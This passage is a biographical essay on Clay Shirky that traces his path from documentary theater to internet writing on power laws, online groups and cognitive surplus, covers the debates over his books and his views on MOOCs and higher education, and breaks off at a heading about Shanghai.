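# Clay Shirky: from internet theorist to New York University's vice provost for AI

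## How did a theater director become a writer on the internet?

Clay Shirky, an American born in Columbia, Missouri, in 1964, worked in the theater before becoming a writer on the social effects of the internet and a senior administrator at New York University (NYU). NYU Journalism's *Clay Shirky* page lists him as vice provost and associate professor. A vice provost reports to the provost, a university's chief academic officer, and oversees one area across all of its schools. Shirky's area is AI and technology in education, so his name comes up in arguments over what students may do with ChatGPT and similar software. Before he took that post, he had a readership from two books on how people organize online, *Here Comes Everybody* (2008) and *Cognitive Surplus* (2010). He had also taught for years about the social effects of networks at the Interactive Telecommunications Program (ITP), a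 graduate program in NYU's Tisch School of the Arts.

### Plays made from documents

Shirky earned a degree in fine art from Yale in 1986 and moved to New York, where he directed and designed for the stage. His professional biography, as reproduced by Margins, calls the work of his company, Hard Place Theater, "non-fiction theater". The company made its plays by cutting together only existing texts, such as government documents and transcripts. He also designed lighting for other people's work. *Clay Shirky, Creative Advisor + Technology Consultant*, a short biography from the arts organization Location One, lists the experimental companies the Wooster Group and Elevator Repair Service and the choreographer Dana Reitz.

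Two productions in Chicago show how Shirky worked. For *Excerpts From the Attorney General's Report on Pornography*, Shirky staged a federal commission's report as a collage. Hard Place performed it one summer with two local companies, Bailiwick Repertory and City Lit Theater. During the run, Shirky proposed another show to Bailiwick's executive director, David Zak, based on a 1990 Amnesty International report on brutality by the Chicago police. Zak liked the idea but was uneasy about bringing in a white New Yorker to direct a piece on segregation.

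Shirky made *A Preliminary Inquiry Into the Methods Used to Create and Maintain a Segregated Society* with Tanya White, an African American director based in Chicago. The piece had no story. It juxtaposed commission reports with black-power raps, right-wing tirades and jokes, and the directors offered no verdict at the end. White said that things in the piece "just aren't resolved" and that people in the cast hated this.

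These dates are partly inferred. Shirky could not have proposed a show about a 1990 report before that year, so *Excerpts* played in Chicago in the summer of 1990 at the earliest, and the segregation piece followed in 1991 or later.

### From Usenet to the web business

Shirky found the internet at about the same time. He did not own a computer until he was 28, and his mother introduced him to the internet, according to a 2010 Guardian interview that The Hindu reprinted. He said he would call himself addicted for the first two years. In *A Group is its Own Worst Enemy* (2003), a conference talk, he recalled quitting his day job, which he did not name, "a little over 10 years ago" because Usenet, a worldwide system of text discussion groups, was so interesting that he thought it would be big. On Uses This, a site where people describe their equipment, he dated his first set of writing tools,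 a text editor running on a remote machine, from 1993. These accounts suggest that he found the internet in 1992 or early 1993.

One explanation for Shirky's change of career is that he got absorbed in something and took a chance on it, which is fairly thin. Location One gave a less flattering explanation, that he "has never been able to make up his mind".

His first roles online were in advocacy and manual writing. He became vice-president of the New York chapter of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group for the online world. The biography quoted on SourceWatch's *Clay Shirky* page places this "before there was a Web". That cannot be literally true if he came online in 1992, because the Web had opened to outside users the year before, so it presumably means before most people had heard of the Web. He also wrote two books for the computer publisher Ziff-Davis: *The Internet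 by E-Mail*, a guide to the resources available with only an email account, and *Voices from the Net*, a guide to the culture of online groups. KidzSearch's *Clay Shirky* page, a weak source, dates them to 1994 and 1995. Shirky himself said the later book came out in April 1995, "just as that world was being washed away by the web".

These two guides are easy to overlook. The Hindu calls the 2008 book his first, and NYU's biographies date his writing about the internet from 1996, which can only refer to his essays and columns.

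According to the same biography, Shirky was an expert witness on internet culture in *Shea v. Reno*, but nearly every account of his life gets the dates wrong. The case challenged the Communications Decency Act, which President Clinton signed in February 1996 and which made it a crime to knowingly send indecent or "patently offensive" material to minors online. Joe Shea, who published an online newspaper called the American Reporter, sued that same month, and a federal district court in New York struck the law down in July 1996. According to Media Coalition, the Supreme Court struck down the two provisions by nine votes to none on June 26, 1997, in a different case, *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*.

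A day later, the justices affirmed the New York ruling in Shea's case with a one-line order, as the journalist Declan McCullagh reported in *Supreme Court summarily affirms Shea v. Reno CDA case* (1997). Because they wrote no opinion, the case carries less weight as precedent. Biographies that say the Supreme Court struck down the law "in 1996" confuse the two courts. The account of Shirky's testimony comes from his own biography. The subject would have been familiar to him, since he had staged a government report on pornography a few years earlier.

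Shirky then moved into the web business as chief technology officer of Site Specific, a New York web media and design firm, where he built a media-tracking database and software for analyzing server logs (the records a website keeps of its visitors). CKS Group bought the firm and made him vice president of technology for its eastern region. Hunter College then hired him for its Media Studies department, which had never had a professor of new media. He started its courses in the subject, for both undergraduates and graduate students, and helped design a master's degree in Integrated Media Arts. From 1999 to 2001 he was a partner at the Accelerator Group, an investment firm for young companies, where he judged whether a startup's technology was sound. All of this comes from the same biography, reproduced by SourceWatch, which makes the order of the jobs clear but gives years only for the Accelerator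 Group.

After that he divided his time between consulting, writing and part-time teaching. He consulted on decentralized technologies: web services, wireless networks and peer-to-peer systems, in which users' computers connect directly instead of through a central server. His clients included Nokia, the BBC and the Library of Congress. In spring 2003 he ran a meeting for the Library on preserving digital records, and set it up around a wiki, a website that every participant can edit. Shirky said that the organizers had never used a wiki before, and within a couple of days were assuming they would have one at the next meeting.

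Penguin Random House's *Clay Shirky* page lists the Libyan government among his clients. In March 2011 the writer Evgeny Morozov, a critic of optimism about the internet, taunted him over it. Shirky answered that his work for Libya had been one talk to its technology minister in Boston in 2007, about using social software to give coastal towns a say in local tourism policy, and that nothing came of it.

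Shirky taught at ITP as an adjunct, a part-time professor without a permanent post. His courses were about how the shape of a network and the culture of the people on it affect each other. One of them, Social Weather, covered the cues people use to read the mood of an online group and how better software might help them.

### Why a few blogs get most of the readers

Shirky became known for essays he published himself, on his website and a mailing list called "Networks, Economics, and Culture". His best-known essay on blogs is *Power Laws, Weblogs, and Inequality*, from February 2003. Bloggers at the time complained that a small "A-list" of writers got most of the traffic, and they tended to blame cliques or people selling out. Shirky thought this could happen without anyone being at fault. "Diversity plus freedom of choice creates inequality," he wrote, adding that more diversity makes the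 inequality worse.

His argument uses a thought experiment in which a thousand people each pick their ten favorite blogs. If everyone is equally likely to pick any blog, the blogs end up almost equally popular, with small differences due to chance. Suppose instead that earlier choices very slightly influence later ones. Alice picks first, uninfluenced. Bob is a little more likely to pick a blog that Alice picked, Carmen is a little more likely to pick one that both of them like, and so on. By the time the thousand-and-first reader arrives, the early favorites have a large lead. This happens whether people are recognizing good writing, following recommendations, or wanting to read what their friends read. Any tendency to agree, however small, can produce a power law, a distribution in which a few items get a great deal and most get very little.

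Shirky's evidence was a 2002 ranking of 433 blogs by the number of links pointing to them. The top two had 5 percent of the links, the top dozen had 20 percent, and the top 50 had half. Blogs had 31 links on average, but two-thirds had fewer, and the median blog had only 15.

It is less clear whether this is strictly a power law. Shirky gave the basic rule as 1/N, so second place gets half of what first place gets, and tenth place gets a tenth. Among 433 blogs, that rule would give the top two about 23 percent of the links and the top dozen nearly half, far more than they had. He did add that other formulas make the curve steeper or flatter, and links are unequally distributed whichever curve fits best. Still, the mismatch supports a complaint Kevin Marks made in *Power Laws, Blogs, Newspapers and Movies*. Marks called the essay "correct as far as it goes" but objected that Shirky had drawn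 his graphs on ordinary axes. On logarithmic axes a power law appears as a straight line, so readers can see how well the data fit.

Shirky also thought the inequality was mostly fair in 2003. Anyone could start a blog for free, the most popular bloggers would disappear from view if they stopped writing, and their popularity came from hundreds of separate people linking to them. He did not expect this to last. He predicted that newcomers would find it harder each year, the biggest blogs would become broadcasters too busy to answer their readers, and the small ones would become conversations among friends.

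The blogger Shelley criticized this account in Burningbird's *Boys with Toys*, calling Shirky an elitist who encouraged the mistaken belief that social groups must follow fixed statistical patterns. The criticism has some merit. Shirky wrote that changing the distribution would take "global oversight and the application of force", but his own addendum describes a milder remedy. David Sifry, who ran the blog search engine Technorati, had responded to the essay with a list of little-known blogs that were suddenly gaining links. Such a list can shift where readers look without forcing anyone to do anything. The thought experiment shows that some inequality will arise without anyone cheating, but the amount depends partly on what the software shows people.

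### Why online groups need rules

Two months later, on April 24, 2003, Shirky gave the keynote *A Group Is Its Own Worst Enemy* at the O'Reilly Emerging Technology conference in Santa Clara, and a lightly edited text was online by early July. His subject was social software, which he defined as software that supports group interaction. The telephone served pairs of people and television served audiences, but Shirky said the table was the last technology before the internet to change how groups talk together.

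Shirky took his theory from the psychologist W.R. Bion, who ran group therapy in the mid-twentieth century and came to suspect that his patients were jointly defeating the treatment without having agreed to. Bion saw groups drop their stated purpose for one of three easier ones: flirtation, hatred of an outside enemy, or worship of something beyond criticism. Shirky had online examples of each. People who wanted a better Linux desktop, for example, could always rage about Microsoft instead of working through their long list of jobs. Bion concluded that a group needs structure (rules, norms, rituals) to protect it from its own members. Joho the Blog's *[ETech] Clay Shirky Keynote* (2003), a set of notes posted that day, also attributes these patterns to how humans behave in groups, not to the technology.

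Shirky's main example was Communitree, a dial-up bulletin board of the 1970s whose founders believed in open access and free dialogue. Then a high school got modems, and its boys filled the board with obscenities and fart jokes. The founders could not stop them, so they shut the site down. Shirky pointed out that the boys did this without hacking anything. They logged in and posted, which is what the system was for, so the software could not distinguish an attack from normal use.

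From cases like this he concluded that designers have to accept three things: social problems can't be separated from technical ones, some users will care about the group far more than others and form a core, and that core sometimes needs rights that override those of individuals. His example for the third was a vote on Usenet over a proposed group for discussing Tibetan culture. Anyone on Usenet could vote, so people who opposed the discussion could block it for those who wanted it. The proposal failed largely because Chinese students voted against it, on the grounds that Tibet was a region of China and not a country.

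He also named four things to design for:

- Lasting user names, with some cost for changing them, so that people can remember who did what.
- Some way for members in good standing to be visible. In one music-trading group, each newcomer's name carried the name of a sponsor, and if the newcomer misbehaved the group threw out both.
- Barriers to taking part. Shirky said outright that "ease of use is wrong" as a goal if it means ease for the individual, because the real user is the group.
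- Protection from growth. The community site MetaFilter closed its sign-up page whenever press coverage sent a crowd its way.

Shirky's advice is practical, but his evidence for it is a collection of stories. He acknowledged its limits. Asked what makes a large online group succeed, he said he could now answer with confidence, "It depends." At least one of the stories also needed correcting. He had said that regulars of a Usenet group on urban legends set up a private mailing list, the Old Hats, to defend the group against passing strangers. In July 2003 he added a correction from a longtime participant, who said that members in Silicon Valley had started the list to plan a barbecue and that private discussion of the newsgroup came later.

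It can be hard to tell a core group that protects a community from a clique that has captured it. The Tibet case is easy, because one side wanted to talk and the other wanted to stop them. In February, Shirky had listed "some core group seems more connected than the rest of us" among the usual complaints about aging online communities, and had treated it as a side effect of growth. By April, he credited the core group with keeping the community alive. Both can be true of the same people, and he gave no test for when their extra rights have gone too far.

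Programmers took the talk seriously as writing about their own field. Joel Spolsky, a software developer and essayist, included it in his 2005 anthology *The Best Software Writing I*.

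## What did his two books argue, and how well have the arguments held up?

Shirky wrote his essays mostly for people who built or ran software, but he wrote *Here Comes Everybody*, which Penguin published on February 28, 2008, for general readers. He had trouble selling it to publishers, who told him that nobody bought books about the internet, he recalled in *here comes clay shirky*, a 2010 interview in Publishers Weekly. Then Barack Obama's presidential campaign took off, and Shirky said his was the only such book on the shelves.

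*Here Comes Everybody: The Power of Organizing Without Organizations* makes a mostly economic argument. Getting people to work together used to take so much money and effort that only institutions could do it on a large scale. The internet reduced both, so loose groups could take on jobs that no institution would have found worth doing.

### Why groups are expensive

A group's complexity grows faster than its size. In a group of n people, each person can pair up with n − 1 others, and counting every pair once gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Five people make 10 pairs and ten people make 45, so doubling the group more than quadruples the number of pairs.

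Shirky introduces this with a wager. You are standing in line with 35 other people, and one of them bets you fifty dollars that no two people in the line share a birthday. Most people get the odds wrong because they think about themselves and not the group, according to the book extracts in *Shirky_2008*. The 36 people make 630 pairs, and the chance of at least one match is about 83 percent, so the odds favor taking the bet.

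Hierarchy is one way to reduce the number of working relationships a group needs. If nine of ten people report to the tenth, the group can run on 9 relationships instead of 45. But managers cost money, and a big organization needs managers for its managers. An institution exists to take advantage of group effort but uses some of its resources to direct that effort, which Shirky calls the institutional dilemma.

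Shirky built on the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why companies exist if markets work so well that people could simply hire each other for each job. Coase's answer, as Shirky summarized it in *here comes clay shirky* (2008), was that finding out who is available, learning what they offer and making a deal all cost too much. A company lowers these transaction costs by keeping people on a payroll, but only within limits. Above a certain size, the "Coasean ceiling", a company spends so much on managing itself that it stops working well. Below the "Coasean floor", a job has some value, but not enough to cover the overhead of having an organization do it.

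Shirky was most interested in what groups can do that would cost an organization too much to arrange. For example, when bombs went off on London's transport system in July 2005, the photo-sharing site Flickr had pictures before the news media did. As the security writer Schneier pointed out in *Here Comes Everybody Review*, a newspaper can't pay people to wait in Underground stations in case something happens. Passengers with camera phones were already there. They uploaded their photos with shared labels, and the collection came together afterward without anyone assigning the work.

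Some evidence supports the arithmetic too. Shirky advised Meetup, a site for arranging local gatherings, which had begun charging groups a fee. In June 2008 he told the WELL's online Inkwell forum that groups of five or six had mostly disappeared, because organizing so few people was never much of a problem, while groups of dozens or hundreds found the service worth paying for. The formula would predict this, although Shirky was not a neutral observer. A user in the same discussion remembered that "all the air went out of it" where she lived.

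This part of the book has aged well, with one qualification. The photographers could do without an organization of their own because Flickr, a company owned by Yahoo, ran the servers and set the terms.

### From sharing photos to acting as one

Shirky ranks group activities on a ladder by how much each demands of participants. The book's ladder has three rungs (sharing, cooperation and collective action), as the page-numbered extracts in *Quotes & Questions* (2008) confirm, though summaries disagree on the number. At the book's launch Shirky listed four, according to Joho the Blog's *Clay Shirky’s book talk* (2008), because he counted conversation and collaboration separately, whereas the book treats both as forms of cooperation.

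Sharing requires the least from people. You post a photo, and others can use it or ignore it. Cooperation means adjusting what you do to what others are doing. Its harder forms require some joint decisions, as when the people editing a Wikipedia article have to settle on one text, at least for the moment. In collective action, such as a union strike, the group's decision binds every member, including those who voted against it. Shirky says such groups need "rules for losing", and in 2008 he thought real examples online were still rare.

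The falling cost of communication doesn't help equally on every rung of Shirky's ladder. He uses the story of shepherds on a shared pasture, where each gains by letting his own sheep overgraze but all of them bear the damage. Lower communication costs don't change that incentive, so the shepherds still have to divide up the land or agree to coerce each other. His economic argument is therefore strong for sharing but weaker further up the ladder, where his critics later attacked it.

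### What happens to professionals

Professions often form around something scarce. When publishing needed a printing press, it was fairly easy to say who was a journalist, and so who could claim a journalist's legal privileges. Once anyone can publish, publishing no longer distinguishes journalists from everyone else. Shirky calls this change mass amateurization, meaning that amateurs can now do things that used to require a professional, such as reaching a large audience, without becoming professionals themselves.

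Publishers used to select work before printing it because printing was expensive. Online, people publish first and filter afterward by linking, rating or ignoring. Shirky expected this filtering to become more social. He was half right, because readers' clicks and links do feed the sorting, but on the big platforms a company's ranking software determines how much they count.

Some professionals and businesses resist. *Here Comes Everybody* (2009), a reader's notes on the book, includes the case of a French bus company that sued three former customers for sharing a car. Cases like this fit the "Shirky Principle", which holds that "Institutions will try to preserve the problem to which they are the solution." Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and founding editor of Wired, gave the principle its name in April 2010 because the sentence reminded him of the Peter Principle, the rule that people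 in a hierarchy rise to the level of their incompetence.

The book has a milder version of the principle. Shirky wrote that because management takes so much effort, self-preservation "becomes job number one" for an institution, whatever its stated mission (quoted in *Shirky, on institutional change*). But an institution can preserve itself without preserving its problem. The American charity March of Dimes began as a campaign against polio, helped pay for the vaccine, and then survived by turning to birth defects. The principle describes a common temptation, but it's easy to overuse because almost any existing institution has a problem it hasn't finished solving.

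### The lost phone

Shirky thought successful groups needed a promise, a tool and a bargain, which a reader summed up in *Sabbatical, Day 55* (2009) as the why, the how and the rules. The promise has to be big enough to interest people but small enough to believe. The tool has to suit something people already want to do. A better shovel would not make people dig more ditches, according to an extract in *Quotes & Questions*. The bargain, which is what members can expect of each other, is the hardest to get right because much of it goes unstated and the users help to set it.

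The opening case in *Here Comes Everybody* has all three. In late May 2006 a woman left her phone, a Sidekick, in a New York taxi. It held much of the information for her wedding. She bought another for more than $300, and when the phone company copied her data across, she found photos that a girl in Queens had been taking with the old one. Her friend Evan Guttman, a programmer, emailed the girl to ask for the phone back. The girl refused, with racial insults and a threat to hit him with the phone.

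On June 6 Guttman put the story and the photos on a web page. That evening the story appeared on Digg, a news site whose users voted stories up or down, and before long he was getting ten emails a minute. Readers found the girl's full name and address, and one drove past her house and posted the video. The police had recorded the phone as lost, not stolen, so they would do nothing. An officer who was following the story gave Guttman internal paperwork showing how to get the complaint changed. The New York Times covered the case, members of the public complained, and the police relented. On June 15 they arrested the girl, who was 16, and returned the phone. Its owner declined to press charges.

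Guttman's promise was more ambitious than saving a friend $300 but less ambitious than ending theft. He used ordinary tools, namely email, a web page and a discussion forum, although three forums in a row crashed under the traffic. The bargain was that readers gave him their attention and he kept reporting, which he did with forty updates in ten days. The bargain also limited what he could do when people filled the forum with abuse of single mothers and Puerto Ricans, because closing it would have broken his side of the agreement.

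Shirky doesn't present the phone's recovery as a triumph. He asks whether we want a world where a well-off adult can get a teenager arrested and shamed worldwide over something fairly trivial, and answers "yes and no". He also notes that police time is limited and that poor people lose phones too. The book's subtitle doesn't quite fit the story, because the police recovered the phone after the crowd, with a newspaper's help, put pressure on them.

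### How many Wikipedias are there in a year of television?

The second book began with a conversation between Shirky and a television producer who was considering him as a guest. He told her how Wikipedia's volunteers had fought over the article on Pluto after it lost its status as a planet. She asked where people found the time, and he answered that no one who works in TV gets to ask that question.

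Shirky gave a conference talk called "Gin, Television, and Social Surplus" on April 23, 2008, and Edge, an online salon for scientists and writers, published it that August as *Gin, Television, and Cognitive Surplus*. He compared the sitcom to the gin that Londoners drank during the early industrial revolution. He said people sedated themselves until society found a use for having so many of them in one place, and public libraries and wider schooling followed. After the Second World War, he argued, the new surplus was free time, and people spent most of it watching TV.

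Shirky and Martin Wattenberg of IBM estimated that everything on Wikipedia, in every language, had taken about 100 million hours of thought. Americans watched about 200 billion hours of television a year, enough time for 2,000 Wikipedias. Internet users worldwide watched about a trillion hours a year, so spending 1 percent of that time on making and sharing things instead would be enough for 100 Wikipedias a year.

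The sums are right and, if anything, cautious. Spread over roughly 300 million Americans, 200 billion hours a year is less than 13 hours a week each, while Edge's introduction to the talk puts the average in industrialized countries at 20. Shirky also said that Americans spent 100 million hours every weekend watching ads. If people watch equally every day, a weekend has about 1.1 billion viewing hours, so ads would need to fill only 9 percent of them. Edge's transcript gives 98 million hours for Wikipedia, where Matuschak, in *Gin, Television, and Social Surplus*, gives 100 million. The transcript then equates 1 percent of the world's viewing with 98 Wikipedias, when the smaller unit should give 102, so someone seems to have replaced every 100 with 98.

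The hours may not be interchangeable. A person who watches TV after a long shift may not have the energy to spend that hour editing an encyclopedia, and by Shirky's account fewer than 2 percent of Wikipedia's users ever contribute. People who watch less television can also spend the time on other amusements. Nieman Lab compared his figures with a 2010 claim that people played the phone game Angry Birds for 200 million minutes a day. That is 3.3 million hours a day, which in a month adds up to about as much time as Shirky estimated had gone into Wikipedia.

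Shirky argued that doing something is better than doing nothing. Even a lolcat, a picture of a cat with a joke caption, shows viewers that they could make one too. In *Cognitive Surplus*, published in June 2010, he distinguished lolcats, which have communal value because their makers and the makers' friends enjoy them, from more useful work such as Ushahidi, which has civic value because it also helps people who took no part in it. Ushahidi began in Kenya after the disputed election of December 2007, when the blogger Ory Okolloh was collecting reports of violence faster than she could post them, and programmers built a site to map such reports. Shirky thought people would mostly create communal value without encouragement, but that society had to encourage civic value by praising it.

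Some reviewers didn't accept the starting point. Jonah Lehrer objected to treating reading or watching as less worthy than making things. Chris Lehmann, in The Nation in March 2011, doubted that people had wasted their free time before the web and suggested that they had used it well. His objection is a good one, because the talk counts hours of television but not the clubs, unions and churches that people were already running in their spare time.

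### Can people who barely know each other start a revolution?

Malcolm Gladwell made the best-known attack in *Small Change*, which The New Yorker published in October 2010. He began with the four black students who sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, in 1960. He argued that people take such risks alongside close friends and inside disciplined organizations, whereas social media connect acquaintances, who will do many things for each other as long as none requires much sacrifice. He ended with Shirky's story of the lost phone, writing that a world of weak ties was good for helping Wall Street types get their phones back from teenage girls.

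Shirky replied in *The Political Power of Social Media*, in the January/February 2011 issue of Foreign Affairs. He conceded that people with little commitment cannot click their way to a better world, but argued that this did not mean committed people gain nothing from the same tools. His main example was Manila in January 2001, when text messages helped bring more than a million people into the streets and President Joseph Estrada fell within days. He also listed failures, including Belarus in 2006 and Iran in 2009, and admitted that the debate too often relied on competing anecdotes. He concluded from the statistical research that the tools probably do no harm in the short run and may help in the long run, most of all where the public can already restrain the government.

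Weeks later, crowds that had organized partly through Facebook helped force out Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak. That seemed to support Shirky's argument until the army took power again in 2013. Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who studied these protests, gave probably the best account of both results in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017). She argued that movements that can fill a square in days have skipped the slow work through which older movements learned to make decisions together. So Shirky was right that gathering people had become easier, but Gladwell was also right that gathering them is not enough. Shirky himself had ranked making binding decisions as the hardest thing a group can do.

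Evgeny Morozov objected, at length in *The Net Delusion* (2011), that dictators can use the internet too. They can spread propaganda on it, and their secret police can learn an activist's contacts from a list of online friends. Shirky answered that governments face a dilemma, because critics can organize on open networks, but shutting the networks down angers people who had no interest in politics and damages the economy. He wanted the United States to worry less about tools for getting around censorship and more about whether citizens could talk privately among themselves.

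Morozov made the argument personal by joking that Shirky's consulting for the Libyan government explained why dictators were so smart about the web. Shirky's account of his 2007 talk appeared on March 1, 2011, two weeks into the Libyan uprising. He defended the aim of giving Libyans more say in how officials governed them. He added that the best reason to think social media can help citizens is that both citizens and governments believe it can. This is weak evidence, because a frightened government can be wrong about what threatens it.

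Morozov's argument about surveillance and control has held up better than Shirky's. In June 2009 Shirky compared China's internet filters to the Maginot Line, the French forts that faced the wrong way, because the filters kept out foreign material while Chinese users were producing most of the content themselves. But the Chinese government also made domestic companies responsible for policing what their users posted. It kept a huge, lively internet and much of its control over it, although Shirky's dilemma implies that doing both should be very hard.

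### What he took back

Shirky began correcting himself early. In May 2008, three months after his first book came out, he told the WELL's forum that he had come to regret the line about "organizing without organizations", because people who had read only the title thought he was predicting the end of hierarchy. He had explicitly denied this in the first chapter, writing that institutions keep all their absolute advantages but have lost most of their relative advantages over people acting for themselves. In an April review, also titled *Here Comes Everybody*, Slee (2008) heard two voices in the book, one of them perceptive and even-handed, and advised reading it with caution.

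In the same forum, Shirky said he was "no longer a cyber-utopian". He changed his mind after learning of groups in which girls encouraged each other's anorexia. He had first thought of such groups as a side effect of the internet, but came to see them as simply an effect, because making it easier to form groups makes it easier to form harmful ones too. He had used the same example in a talk in July 2005, so he had given up the utopian view well before he published either book.

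In August 2008, the publisher Tim O'Reilly raised an issue that neither of these corrections addressed, which was who owned the tools. In an essay that Edge printed above the transcript of Shirky's talk, he warned that unless applications shared their data about people and their connections, the first company to collect enough of it would become "the master of that domain".

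## How did he come to an administrator's job at NYU?

Shirky had taught part-time at ITP for about ten years when NYU hired him full-time in 2010. The new job made him both distinguished writer in residence in journalism and assistant arts professor at Tisch, according to the press release in Poynter's *Shirky joins NYU as full-time faculty member*. NYU Shanghai's biography lists him as full-time faculty from fall 2004, which looks like a mistake, since NYU announced the full-time job six years later. In fall 2010 he also taught a course called New Media and Public Action as a visiting lecturer at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which studies the press and politics.

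He had been a full-time academic for only about two years when he began warning other academics that the internet was about to do to them what it had done to record companies.

### Napster and the free online course

In 2012 several new companies offered free university-style courses online to anyone who signed up, known as massive open online courses, or MOOCs. That November, Shirky's essay "Napster, Udacity, and the Academy" compared the role of one of these companies, Udacity, in higher education to Napster's in music. Record companies had sued Napster, a file-sharing service, out of business in 2001, but too late to get their customers back to the old way of buying music. Shirky expected universities to "screw this up as badly as the music people did", as Times Higher Education's *THE Scholarly Web* (2013) quoted him.

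Shirky found it odd that college students could read the best books by anyone, anywhere, but heard lectures only from people their college employed. He thought this had not seemed strange before because nobody had a good way to publish lectures, according to the extracts in Colgate University's *Napster, Udacity, and the Academy* (2013). He thought MOOCs could reach people whom colleges served badly or not at all, much as phonographs brought symphonies to people who couldn't get to a concert hall. Because anyone could watch and criticize the courses, he expected them to improve faster than colleges could cut costs or take more students.

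Udacity could fail, as Napster had, and the forecast could still come true. Holbo (2013), in *Shirky, Udacity and the University*, found this kind of prophecy sensible but frustrating, because it hedges. It is also hard to test, because if the leading company's failure doesn't count against the forecast, it isn't obvious what would.

Aaron Bady, then a doctoral candidate at Berkeley, replied at length in Inside Higher Ed. He thought teaching was too unlike music for the comparison to help, but he was more bothered by what the argument implied about people who disagreed with it. If institutions always try to preserve the problem they solve, a professor who defends the university only confirms the rule. Bady answered that institutions often do this, but "often is not always".

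Bady also doubted that openness would make the courses good. After an academic called Udacity's statistics course "amazingly, shockingly awful", the company's founder promised improvements, which Shirky took as a sign that public criticism worked. Bady pointed out that fixing a course costs much more than promising to, and that Udacity answered first to its investors.

Bady's best point was about access. Shirky had said that critics should compare MOOCs with the expensive, mediocre education many Americans were getting, not with Yale. But Shirky's examples were Kaplan and the University of Phoenix, both for-profit schools. Bady had put himself through Ohio State with part-time jobs and $20,000 in loans, and no class in his major had more than 30 students. He argued that states had once paid for that kind of education on a large scale and were now choosing to stop, so a free online course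 looked good only to someone who had forgotten about public universities.

In *Your Massively Open Offline College Is Broken*, his 2013 answer to Bady and the writer Maria Bustillos, Shirky called MOOCs "a lightning strike on a rotten tree" and said he wanted to talk about the tree. If you picked a thousand American students at random, he wrote, and removed everyone at a university or liberal arts college in the US News top 100 lists, about 900 would be left. He said people should picture a typical college as Houston Community College, with 63,000 students, rather than Swarthmore, with 1,500. Tuition and fees at public four-year colleges had risen 72 percent in a decade, while the market value of a bachelor's degree had fallen 15 percent.

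He also distinguished what a class costs a college from the price students pay. Microphones had let one professor lecture to hundreds while cheap teaching assistants ran the discussion sections, so each student cost less to teach but paid no less. He accused academics of welcoming anything that lowered their costs but fighting anything that might lower the price. San Jose State University was trying out Udacity courses at $150 each, while the University of California's online program charged $1,400.

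Bady and Shirky agreed that a lot of students were getting a bad deal. Bady wanted states to pay for public universities again, but Shirky didn't believe that state legislators ever would. Shirky's figures, even if all correct, show that the existing system was failing people, but not that people would learn from the replacement.

Shirky himself called the San Jose experiment disastrous in *Principles of Humility in Educational Technology* (2019), writing that students failed their math courses in record numbers and the university scrapped the program. Udacity turned mainly to job training, and the consulting firm Accenture bought it in 2024. Shirky's claim that the company left higher education entirely after San Jose is a bit too strong, because in 2014 Georgia Tech started an online master's degree in computer science with Udacity as its partner.

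In 2019 Shirky concluded that about 2 percent of people can give themselves an excellent education from good materials alone, and that everyone else needs human contact. In 2013 he had mocked Pepperdine University's provost for saying something similar, though partly because Pepperdine was selling online degrees at the time. Bady was more right than Shirky about MOOCs. Online study did spread, as Shirky expected, but much of the growth was at universities that charge tuition and employ teachers.

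### The end of the golden age

On January 29, 2014, Shirky published a gloomier essay, *The End of Higher Education's Golden Age*. He wrote that the biggest danger to colleges was that they were "perfectly adapted to an environment that no longer exists", and he no longer presented technology as the main threat.

Shirky's argument is mostly historical. In the first half of the twentieth century, only about 5 percent of American adults had been to college. After the Second World War, discharged soldiers arrived in large numbers, and money came with them. Decades of rising income let universities do research for government and industry, train professionals and maintain the liberal arts, while hiring more faculty and asking senior professors to teach less. This was the golden age of the essay's title. When the money stopped growing, about 40 years before the essay, colleges kept their habits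 and covered the shortfall with small changes that each seemed reversible. Shirky compared them to an embezzler who at first takes only what he plans to return. By 2014, he argued, most colleges could no longer afford to support a full-time faculty and also give students a decent education at a reasonable price.

Shirky thought it was hopeless to wait for legislators to come to the rescue, since pleas to them had been failing for nearly 40 years, according to an extract in *The Party's Over for Higher Education*. Colleges already served far more high-school graduates badly or not at all than they served well, and he wrote that this unmet demand "will go somewhere". The Dish's *Colleges Are Slow Learners* (2014) quoted his advice to academics to stop obsessing over elite students and schools and to stop thinking of themselves as irreplaceable.

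The sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom gave the essay an "eh". In *A Drive-by Post* (2014), she said that Shirky wasn't wrong, but that his scope was narrow and that he treated causes as running one way when they ran both ways. She couldn't see how someone could talk about globalization and a divided labor market and then propose to fix them by dismantling higher education. Her complaint is fair, because if employers demand degrees for jobs that didn't use to need them, a cheaper degree helps the student who gets one but doesn't change the jobs.

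Shirky later had some evidence for his forecast. In Times Higher Education's *Good delivery, not technology, ‘saved teaching during pandemic’* (2022), he said that more American colleges had closed than opened every year since 2010, and that large numbers of students had moved to institutions with online courses. Closures are an imperfect test of the forecast, though, because many of the schools that closed were for-profit, and a college that can't afford everything on Shirky's list can stay open for a long time by charging more or replacing full-time professors with part-timers.

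### Lids down

That September Shirky asked students in his fall seminar to put away their laptops, tablets and phones. He had taught classes about the internet since 1998 and had always let students decide for themselves, because they were adults. A ban also felt like cheating, because he thought it was his job to be more interesting than the distractions. But he noticed that students were more distracted each year, even though he was teaching much the same material. Whenever he asked for "lids down", the conversation brightened and some students seemed relieved.

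In *Why Clay Shirky Banned Laptops, Tablets and Phones from His Classroom*, Shirky (2014) argued that multitasking is exhausting and makes people worse at the work they are trying to do, including remembering it later. People keep doing it because it feels good, and software companies design their alerts to be hard to ignore. For a while he still thought he could tell students about the research and let them decide. An experiment changed his mind. People who multitasked on a laptop during a lecture did worse on a test afterward, and so did people who could see their screens. Shirky compared this to second-hand smoke. The choice to use a laptop isn't only the user's if the screen makes it harder for other students to learn.

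Shirky drew on W.R. Bion, as he had in his 2003 talk on online groups, to argue that a seminar, like an online group, needs rules. He reasoned that everyone wants the class to be good, but each person is also tempted to check one message.

Steven Krause's *enough with the no laptops in classrooms already* (2014) objected that most people multitask at some level all the time. One of Shirky's readers asked a harder question, whether the ban covered students who need a laptop because of a disability. His published rule made an exception only for assignments that required a device. The experiment also involved a lecture, while Shirky was teaching a seminar, where people are supposed to talk to each other. That difference probably helps his case, since a distracted student in a seminar also detracts from the discussion.

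### Running the network in Shanghai

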